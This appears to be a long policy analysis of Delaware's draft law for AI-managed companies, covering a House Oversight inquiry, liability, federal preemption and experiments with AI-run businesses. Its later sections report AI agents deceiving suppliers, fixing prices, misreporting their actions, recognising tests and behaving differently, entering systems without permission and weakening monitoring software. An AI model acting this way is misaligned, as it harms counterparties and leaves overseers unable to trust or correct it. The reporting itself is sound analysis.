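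The best reply to concerns about a race to the bottom is that businesses can already form AI-run LLCs with no minimum capital. Even an AIC with a weakened top-up duty might protect strangers better than those LLCs do. This is a fair argument for the current draft, but it would be much less convincing if competition removed the capital rules and left the liability shield.

Other states could resist by applying their own accident law, and perhaps by refusing to recognise the liability shield. Mark Roe argued in *Delaware's Competition* (2003) that the federal government has always limited Delaware more than other states have, because it can replace state company law whenever it chooses. Congress also represents places where AICs might do harm but that receive no share of Delaware's fees.

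## The House Oversight inquiry and the powers of Congress

Congress began to investigate the AIC before any Delaware legislator had introduced the bill. On October 26, 2026, James Comer, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer, a Democrat, and gave him until November 9 to provide documents. Comer's press release, which Targeted News Service carried the next day, announced an investigation of "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency" in the Delaware plan.

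Comer requested documents about the proposed company form, including details of safety assessments and industry involvement, according to TechSpot. He also warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI.

Meyer's office told Ars Technica, a technology news site, that it was reviewing the letter. By early December, no fuller answer, documents or subpoena had become public. Delaware may have replied privately, since committees do not always publish what they receive.

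### The allegations and the draft bill

Comer mainly alleges that the new form would let owners escape responsibility for reckless conduct by AI. The draft partly supports this. Suppose Harbor Coffee's agent ignores repeated smoke alarms to keep deliveries on time, and the printing works next door burns down. Storing coffee is within the company's stated purpose, so none of the express exceptions to the liability shield would clearly apply. A court would presume that the agent intended any damage a prudent person could have foreseen, but that presumption does not extend to the owner.

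The allegation is overstated if it means owners would never pay. Harbor Holdings would be liable for its own negligence if it knew about the alarms and left the agent running, and the duty to top up the company's capital might make it pay for all the fire damage. An owner can also run the same agent through an LLC today, with limited liability and no minimum capital, so Comer's objection applies at least as strongly to existing law.

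Safety assessments could show whether officials considered such a fire and whether they believed the top-up duty covered it. A judge interpreting the draft would give these assessments little weight, because they are private memos that legislators never saw. The legislature could settle the draft's meaning by adding a sentence to the bill.

Comer also alleged that the form invites abuse. A typical abuse of company law is to set up a shell company, take customers' money and let the company fail. The sandbox would be a poor place to try this, because applicants would have to disclose their key staff's convictions and the Secretary of State could suspend a company on reasonable suspicion. A fraudster could form an ordinary Delaware LLC without that scrutiny.

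The allegation is stronger against the permanent version that Secretary Patibanda-Sanchez hopes for. If the Sandbox Committee no longer vetted each company, the gaps in chapter 81 would matter much more. The chapter has no test of who controls the member and no clear ban on circular ownership, and the public certificate does not identify the software. The requested documents would be useful if they showed that someone had asked how a dishonest owner might exploit these gaps.

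The third allegation is that undisclosed interests may be using state AI projects to hold back competitors. The public record supports the part about disclosure, since Delaware has not named the members of the Secretary's working group, the other private partners in the project, or the terms of its partnership with Norm Ai. Norm Ai's involvement is public, however, because its chief executive announced the partnership in *Fortune*.

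No public evidence supports the part about competitors. The draft would impose nothing on a business that stayed out of the sandbox, so a rival developer could ignore it. A participant might gain an advantage if the Committee waived a rule for it but not for its rivals. A company that helped design the programme might also find it easier to sell agents to participants. These possibilities are reasons to ask about influence, but they don't show that anyone sought it for this purpose.

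Karl Baker (2026) reported in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* that a new political group linked to the AI industry paid for advertisements in Delaware's 2026 Democratic primary for attorney general. The attorney general would sit on the Sandbox Committee, but no published evidence connects the advertisements with the AIC.

The documents could do the most to resolve this third allegation. A membership list, the agreement with Norm Ai and the drafters' emails would show who asked for which clauses. Delaware could publish these without waiting for Congress. A Delaware citizen could also request the agreement under the state's Freedom of Information Act, because the draft's exemption for sandbox records is not yet law.

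### From a letter to a subpoena

Comer's letter is only a request, which Meyer could legally ignore. Congressional committees often start with a request because many recipients cooperate at least partly. The House Oversight Committee's published lists of letters include one to the governor of Washington in September 2025 and one to the mayor of Los Angeles a year later.

A subpoena is a legal order, and the committee's rules let the chairman issue one without a vote. If Meyer refused to comply, the House could vote to hold him in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which would decide whether to prosecute. Contempt of Congress is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in jail. The House could instead ask a federal court to order him to produce the documents.

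Either route can take years. In April 2019 the same committee, then under Democratic control, subpoenaed President Trump's accountants for his financial records. The dispute went to the Supreme Court, and the two sides did not settle it until September 2022.

Congress may investigate only subjects on which it could legislate. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court reversed a witness's contempt conviction because a House committee had not made clear how its questions related to the subject of its inquiry. The Court added that Congress has no power to expose people's affairs for the sake of exposure. Comer's warning about federal legislation helps him because it connects his requests to a law Congress might pass. House rules also give his committee unusual authority to investigate almost any matter.

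A committee's power to compel a state government to hand over its records is less clear, and the Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on it. Earlier disputes suggest that a determined state can resist for a long time. In 2016 the House Science Committee subpoenaed the attorneys general of New York and Massachusetts over their investigations of ExxonMobil. Both refused, arguing that Congress had no authority to supervise state law enforcement, and the committee never took them to court.

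In an older case that did reach the courts, Austin Tobin, head of the port authority shared by New York and New Jersey, withheld internal documents from a House subcommittee, and a trial judge convicted him of contempt. A federal appeals court reversed the conviction in *Tobin v. United States* (1962). It held that the House had not clearly authorised so broad a search, so it did not decide the constitutional question. Meyer could make a similar argument against a subpoena for every email about the AIC, but it would be weaker against a narrow demand for safety assessments and the Norm Ai agreement.

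Comer could subpoena Norm Ai more easily than the state, because a private company cannot claim a state's sovereignty. The company should have copies of any written agreement and of its messages to officials, but probably not the state's internal assessments or a full record of whom else the Secretary consulted.

### The new Congress

Comer has little time left to do any of this as chairman. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and a House committee's subpoenas expire with it, although the next committee can reissue them. The party that won the House majority in the November 3 election will choose the next chair.

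Comer is unlikely to remain chair whichever party holds the majority. Republican rules ordinarily limit a member to three consecutive terms as the party's leader on a committee, and Comer has led the Oversight Republicans since 2020, so he would need a waiver from his party as well as a Republican majority. Under a Democratic majority, the obvious candidate would be Robert Garcia of California, the committee's senior Democrat.

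A Republican successor could continue the inquiry. A Democrat would have less political reason to press a Democratic governor, though one worried about AI companies' influence might still want to see the documents. Republicans in the minority could keep writing letters but could not issue subpoenas.

The change of Congress would come in the same month that Delaware's legislature is expected to take up the bill, so state legislators will be better placed than Comer to get answers. They could ask Patibanda-Sanchez at a public hearing to name her working group, and refuse to vote until she did, without raising any question about federal power.

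### How Congress could block or limit AICs

The simplest federal response would be a law forbidding states to create companies managed by AI, but such a law might be unconstitutional. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting. The Court held that Congress may not dictate what laws a state legislature can or cannot pass.

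Congress can achieve nearly the same result by regulating businesses directly. It could bar any company whose legal manager is software from doing business across state lines. Delaware could keep its statute, but federal law would override it wherever the two conflicted. Harbor Coffee could not easily avoid such a law by selling only in Delaware, because its beans come from abroad. The Supreme Court also lets Congress regulate local trade if, in total, that trade substantially affects the national market.

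A ban on AICs alone would do little about the danger Comer describes. The Pennsylvania wholesaler could still use an LLC with its bookkeeper as a passive manager. A ban that also covered companies "effectively" run by software would include that arrangement, but its scope would be difficult to define because thousands of ordinary businesses already let programs set prices or order stock.

Congress could instead leave the form unchanged and pass a statute making the owner of any company liable for harm done by its AI agent when the company cannot pay. That would answer the allegation about escaping responsibility, and it would also cover AI-run LLCs. The statute would have to be explicit. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a federal pollution law did not make parent companies liable for their subsidiaries merely for owning and controlling them, because Congress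 had not plainly said so.

Congress can also attach conditions to federal grants, but each condition must be clear and related to the purpose of the grant, and the state must have a real choice to refuse the money. A condition on highway grants would be harder to defend because Delaware's company law has little to do with highways. A condition on grants for AI projects would be easier to defend, but it would give the state less reason to comply.

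### Where federal preemption stands

Congress has argued about preempting state AI laws, or overriding them with federal law, since May 2025, when the House passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium that July. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a national standard. An executive order cannot repeal a state's statute, so the administration still needs a favourable court ruling or an act of Congress.

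Republican leaders of the House Science Committee also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2025 to review existing federal and state AI laws, according to MeriTalk's *House GOP leaders seek GAO review of AI laws nationwide*. In 2026, technology companies lobbied Congress to override state AI rules. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reported that a dozen congressional aides travelled to Austin to meet Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies that supported the override. Comer's suspicion that industry is shaping AI policy out of public view could apply to Congress as well as Delaware.

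In July, House members from both parties introduced a bill drawn from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act. The bill would provide for audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced models, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It might apply to the developer of Harbor Coffee's agent, but it would not decide whether the agent could manage a company. By September lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI, although *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) cautioned that they might not act quickly.

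Most of these efforts would not stop the AIC, because they target state laws that restrict AI, whereas Delaware's draft would permit a new use of it. The House's 2025 moratorium made an exception for laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or help people deploy it, and Delaware would have had a good argument that its sandbox qualified. The restrictions Comer has in mind would therefore need different wording from the moratorium his party's majority passed.

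### Tax numbers and bank accounts

Even without new legislation, federal rules would require an AIC to involve a human being. Harbor Coffee would need an employer identification number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to pay staff and, in practice, to open a bank account. The application must name a "responsible party", the individual who ultimately owns or controls the company or its money. Only government bodies may name an entity instead. The responsible party must normally have a personal taxpayer number, which an AI agent cannot get.

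The IRS also does not accept a nominee, someone who lends their name but has little authority over the company's assets. Harbor Holdings therefore could not safely name its member representative, whose only stated job under the Delaware draft is to receive papers. It would probably have to name an executive of the Pennsylvania wholesaler and tell the IRS within 60 days if that person changed.

Being named on the form does not make the executive liable for the company's debts, but payroll tax is an exception to limited liability. An employer must withhold tax from wages and pass it to the government. If it does not, the IRS can collect the full amount from any person who was responsible for paying it and willfully did not.

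Suppose Harbor Coffee's agent withholds $60,000 in taxes from its drivers' wages and spends it on beans. An executive with authority over the company's money who discovers this and lets the agent keep paying suppliers before the IRS could personally owe the $60,000. Delaware's liability shield would not protect the executive, because federal tax law overrides it. If nobody at the wholesaler noticed, the IRS would find it much harder to prove that a human had acted willfully. An owner that never looked at the accounts might therefore be safer than one that did, although courts can treat reckless disregard of an obvious risk as willful.

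Banks have to identify people too, under a federal rule in force since 2018. A bank opening an account for a company must generally identify every individual who owns 25% or more of it, directly or through other companies. It must also identify one individual with significant responsibility for managing or directing the company. The rule covers companies formed by filing a document with a state, so it would cover an AIC.

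To check ownership, the bank would look through Harbor Holdings to the wholesaler's shareholders. If five cousins each owned 20% of the wholesaler, none would reach the threshold, and the bank would have only the name of the person in charge. An ordinary company would name its chief executive or managing member. Harbor Coffee's manager would be software. The bank would have to decide whether an executive at the wholesaler who could replace the agent, but did not run the business, counted as the person in charge, and a cautious bank might refuse the account instead.

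An AIC could not easily operate without a bank, because the draft requires it to hold its minimum capital in cash or short-term securities, and brokers must make checks similar to a bank's. The bank's records could help investigators find the people behind a dishonest AIC, but the printer and the hotels would have no general right to see them. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring many small companies to report their human owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

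## Would a separate company form make AI agents more accountable?

Comer sees the AIC as a way for owners to escape responsibility. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez see it as a way to make AI agents accountable. Their argument in *Fortune* rests on five premises:

1. AI agents will trade whether or not the law provides for it.
2. Without a legal form, responsibility for an agent's conduct has no clear target.
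3. A registered company with its own money supplies that target.
4. A supervised test would produce knowledge at low risk.
5. If the United States offers no such form, the activity will move offshore.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. If the law can already hold somebody responsible for an agent, a new company may mainly limit what that person owes.

### Agents already trade

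The first premise is true. In late November 2026, Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses, set up 15 online businesses for agents to run. Each had a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take card payments, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Andon Labs did not need a new kind of company to set any of this up.

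The main objection to the backers' conclusion is that lawmakers could leave company law alone and hold whoever runs the software responsible for what it does. The backers write as if the only alternative to a new legal form were banning autonomous commerce, which they expect would fail. Agents still depend on people and firms to rent them premises, open their accounts and process their payments, and lawmakers can regulate agents through them without a ban.

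The backers could reply that rules that work for a few experiments may not work for millions of agents, a scale Arbel and colleagues expect very soon. This is a good reason to prepare, but lawmakers could also prepare through registration, compulsory insurance or stricter liability for owners.

### A known owner with money

Suppose the Pennsylvania wholesaler runs the coffee agent itself, without forming a company for it. If the agent takes a hotel's money and sends nothing, the hotel sues the wholesaler. Courts have been reluctant to accept that the software is to blame. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered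 the airline to pay the passenger about C$800. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who develops or uses an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

An agent's description of itself does not change who is responsible. Luna, the agent that manages the San Francisco shop Andon Market, told Sherwood News "I own and operate Andon Market" and described people at Andon Labs as a board of advisers. But Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the staff, so a customer who slipped on a wet floor would have an obvious company to sue.

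Existing law does have a gap. An employer is automatically liable when an employee carelessly injures someone at work, but the law treats software as a tool. The printer whose building burned down would therefore ordinarily have to prove that the wholesaler itself was careless in choosing, instructing or supervising the agent. If the wholesaler had tested the agent thoroughly and it still switched off the cooling, the printer might lose. Werbach argues more broadly that tort, contract and agency law are not enough to deal with AI agents, because the law must first be able to identify who is responsible, trace what caused the harm and establish who had authority.

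An AIC would narrow this gap. The draft bill makes the manager the company's legal agent and presumes that the manager intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts. The printer would therefore find it easier to win a lawsuit against an AIC than against the wholesaler, but might collect much less.

The table covers the $3 million fire described earlier, assuming that the wholesaler has $10 million, the printer wins in every case, and the owner of each separate company took out as much money as the rules allowed just before the fire.

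| Who ran the agent | What the printer could collect |
|---|---|
| The wholesaler itself | $3 million |
| An ordinary LLC | About $353,000 |
| An AIC, if the liability shield prevails | About $574,000 |
| An AIC, if the owner's top-up duty covers accidents | $3 million, if the owner can pay |

The objection that an AIC reduces liability therefore holds for a business that would otherwise have run the agent itself, but not for one that would otherwise have used an LLC, as a careful wholesaler probably would. Baker's criticism that the liability shield is too generous applies to the AIC, and more strongly to the LLC.

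A legislature could make these lawsuits easier to win without creating a new type of company. It could hold every business liable for its agent's careless acts as if an employee had committed them. The wholesaler would then owe the printer $3 million even if it had supervised the agent well. In this case, that would do more for accountability than an AIC whose owner might owe nothing.

### An owner nobody can find

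Suppose that someone rents a server under a false name, gives an agent some stablecoins and tells it to sell coffee. The agent collects deposits from twenty Delaware hotels and delivers nothing. Each hotel has a good claim, but the backers are right that in this case there is nobody to hold responsible.

An experiment by the research company Bottleneck Labs shows how little such a scheme would need. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave each of seven agents $300 and a computer, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. One, running on the model Qwen 3.8, sent so much unsolicited email that its email providers blocked it. It then sent strangers invoices totaling more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The researchers voided the invoices and published what had happened, which an anonymous operator would have no reason to do.

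Delaware's voluntary programme would not reach that operator, because protection from a company's debts is worth nothing to someone whom no creditor can find.

The backers' best reply is that honest agents would form AICs and customers would learn to avoid agents that didn't. A hotel, for example, could refuse to pay a deposit to any AI-run supplier not on Delaware's register. Arbel and colleagues expect some pressure of this kind on A-corps, their proposed companies run by AI, but doubt it would be enough. Customer pressure would not have protected the printer, which never chose to deal with the agent that burned down its building. A buyer of illegal goods may prefer an anonymous seller. Other businesses may decide not to check whether a supplier is registered, because checking costs money and they cannot easily be blamed for what they did not know.

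An agent can also falsely claim to represent a real company. The hypothetical coffee fraudster could tell its agent to sign emails "Harbor Coffee AIC". A hotel that looked up the name would find a real company on the register, but the certificate would not let the hotel check whether the email came from that company's agent. The register that Arbel and colleagues propose would store a cryptographic key for each company, so a customer's computer could verify a message much as a browser verifies a website. The register could also show an agent's spending limit, such as $10,000 per contract. Delaware could add both features to its register.

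Even a better register would not help much if the worst operators stayed off it, so Arbel and colleagues want to make registration compulsory. Agents that did significant business would need valid credentials, and the businesses and platforms that dealt with them would have to check those credentials or risk sharing liability. The credentials would work somewhat like a payment card, which a shop can verify without learning everything about the cardholder. Arbel and colleagues also suggest a lighter version that would apply only in fields such as finance, health care and driving.

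A mandate could burden ordinary businesses, because a café that used an agent to order milk might need to register a company for it. Delaware also could not impose a mandate on the whole country. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez might still argue that any mandate would need a company form that works, and that the sandbox would help to develop one. This is a reasonable case for a trial, but on this argument the trial itself would do nothing about untraceable owners.

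Some owners are easy to find but have no money. If a student's trading agent causes $100,000 of damage, the victim knows whom to sue but will probably recover very little. An AIC's minimum capital would help compensate the victim, but a student who could not afford it would run the agent without an AIC, so the draft would leave that victim no better off.

### Would the business move offshore?

The backers predict that without a "careful, accountable" home in the United States, autonomous commerce will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure. But people who want to be anonymous would not choose Delaware's sandbox, which would require them to open their records to the state. Those willing to give their names have little reason to go abroad, because they can already run an agent through a Delaware LLC.

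Moving abroad would not free a business from American law either. If a company formed in Argentina sold coffee to hotels in Delaware, the hotels could ordinarily sue it in Delaware over those sales. Collecting a judgment would be harder if the company kept its assets in Buenos Aires. But a coffee business needs a warehouse near its customers, and a court can order the sale of the beans stored there.

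The prediction is more plausible for businesses that exist only as software, such as a translation service or a trading fund. If Milei's proposal became law, Argentina could offer such a business a company with no owner, which Delaware's draft would not allow. An operator who wanted that would go to Argentina whether or not Delaware had AICs. The sandbox would also exclude any business that sells to individuals, so it could keep only a small part of this commerce in the United States.

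### What tests of AI-run businesses have found

The premise about knowledge is easier to examine because private companies already run tests of this kind. The natural objection to offering a liability shield is that these companies run their tests without one. The backers can answer that private experimenters choose what to publish and that their experiments rarely lead to court decisions. The backers also promised the General Assembly "a full record", but the draft's confidentiality rules would keep much of it from most legislators.

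Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for Andon Market, gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. By August, four months after opening, the shop had made sales but no profit. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* put the rent at $7,500 a month, so rent alone would use up the $100,000 in a little over 13 months.

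In the first two weeks, Luna mishandled staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. An OECD incident summary, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), reports that Luna also gave false accounts of what it had done and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. An AI system wrote that summary, so it is weaker evidence than the other reports.

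The best-documented episode involves an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, but the employee kept arriving late. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. Andon Labs also employs all the staff itself, on guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Delaware's draft would not require any of these safeguards.

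Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm in much the same way. Human baristas make the coffee, and an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini, manages nearly everything else. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that by early May, about three weeks after opening, the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its budget left. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported that Mona also ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and wrote to the city's regulators in the names of two staff members. By November, the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that on many days the AI model cost as much to run as the café took in, or more.

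In the newest test, Andon Labs allowed no human help. Three leading models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours from November 30. The table uses results from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $503 |
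| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little, having determined that doing nothing was the most profitable course, according to *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Claude's businesses took in $698 but spent more. Few human founders would make a profit in their first 77 hours either, so the test is better evidence of how agents behave than of whether they could eventually succeed.

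Agents do much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the September 2026 leaderboard, finishing with an average of $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, so the best model made about a quarter of that.

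The difficulty of finding customers probably explains much of the gap between the simulated profits and the real losses. People walk past a vending machine and buy from it if the stock and prices are right, whereas whoever runs a new website has to find buyers. Harbor Coffee would fall somewhere between the two. Buying and reselling one product resembles the simulation, but the agent would first have to persuade hotels to change suppliers.

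How the models made their money matters more for a liability law. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models deceived simulated suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it actually had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. An older model, Claude Opus 5, had proposed or joined price-fixing cartels in all six of its games against competitors. GPT-6 Astra never lied and still earned the most, so good results did not depend on this conduct.

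A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth on the benchmark in November, and that its reasoning showed it recognised the test and recalled details from the original paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints as part of the test, and it placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. An agent in Delaware's sandbox would also have reason to suspect a test, because it would have to tell every customer that its business was a temporary one. How it behaved there might be a poor guide to how it would behave in a permanent company.

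Results from before 2026 are out of date, but they show how quickly the models have changed. In the original version of the simulation, the best models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that failed (Petersson, 2025, *Vending-Bench*). A model might misread a delivery date, for instance, and never recover. In the first phase of Project Vend, in spring 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, while workers from Andon Labs stocked the shelves. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) attributes the loss to accumulated mistakes and to discounts that customers exploited.

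A second phase later in 2025 went better, but Anthropic had introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and additional agents at the same time, so nobody could tell which change had helped. The agents were still willing to agree in advance on a price for a large delivery of onions, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 federal law bans onion futures. When Anthropic and Andon Labs put a machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, people there quickly manipulated the agent, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

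By June 2026 these experiments had grown into shops and cafés. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described the original aim as letting an agent run a business with no human input. None of the physical businesses has achieved that. People still sign the leases, handle the goods and step in when the agent loses track of something important.

### Records, stated purposes and the off switch

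Some of the most serious agent failures of 2026 did not involve running a business. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. In Anthropic's cases, the agents were in cybersecurity tests that their instructions described as simulations, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the agents had discounted signs that the systems were real. Delaware's draft relies on three safeguards against agent failures: records of what the agent does, a stated purpose that limits its business, and the power to shut it down.

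The first safeguard depends on the agent, because the draft requires the manager to document its own actions. Suppose Harbor Coffee's agent invents a competitor's price to get a discount from a roaster. Its record might accurately state that it negotiated a lower price by email, without mentioning the invented price. Andon Labs could identify false statements in its simulation only because it could compare each model's emails, notes and reasoning with the prices the model had seen. OpenAI has also described agents that weakened the software monitoring them, including one that then falsely denied it. Software that the agent cannot alter should therefore keep the record.

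A complete record would be too long for a person to check. A model produces 60 to 100 million tokens, or fragments of words, in one simulated year of running a vending machine. Sixty million tokens is about 45 million words, which would take a person 3,000 hours to read. The Sandbox Administrator would need other software to search the records of even one AIC, and would have to decide which supplier to trust. Norm Ai sells such software, so the conflict of interest over its role would matter here too.

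A stated purpose would rule out few of the failures in these tests. It limits which business a company may enter but not how the company behaves in that business. Harbor Coffee's agent could lie to roasters, fix prices with a rival or break into a supplier's computer to read its price list, all while buying and selling coffee. Other laws forbid such conduct, but the stated purpose would add nothing to them. A technical limit would do more. For example, a payment card could work only with approved suppliers and decline anything above $10,000. The draft does not require such a limit, though the Committee could.

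The power to shut an agent down is the most valuable of the three, but somebody has to notice the problem first. The agent in the Bottleneck Labs test billed strangers for thousands of dollars within three days. When one of OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government health portal in June, the government did not hear about it until September. Harbor Holdings could report only what it had noticed, and the draft does not require the company to have anyone watch the agent. The Secretary of State could suspend the company on reasonable suspicion, but she would probably learn of the problem from a customer's complaint.

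Stopping the software would not undo what it had already done. Bottleneck Labs had to void the invoices and disable the email accounts itself. Its Qwen agent had turned to invoices only after the email providers blocked it, so an agent blocked from one channel may switch to another. Someone would have to freeze the bank account and cards of Harbor Coffee's agent, cancel its passwords and contact every hotel with an open order to stop it properly. The wind-down plan in each application could assign those tasks to a named person who is on call whenever the agent is trading.
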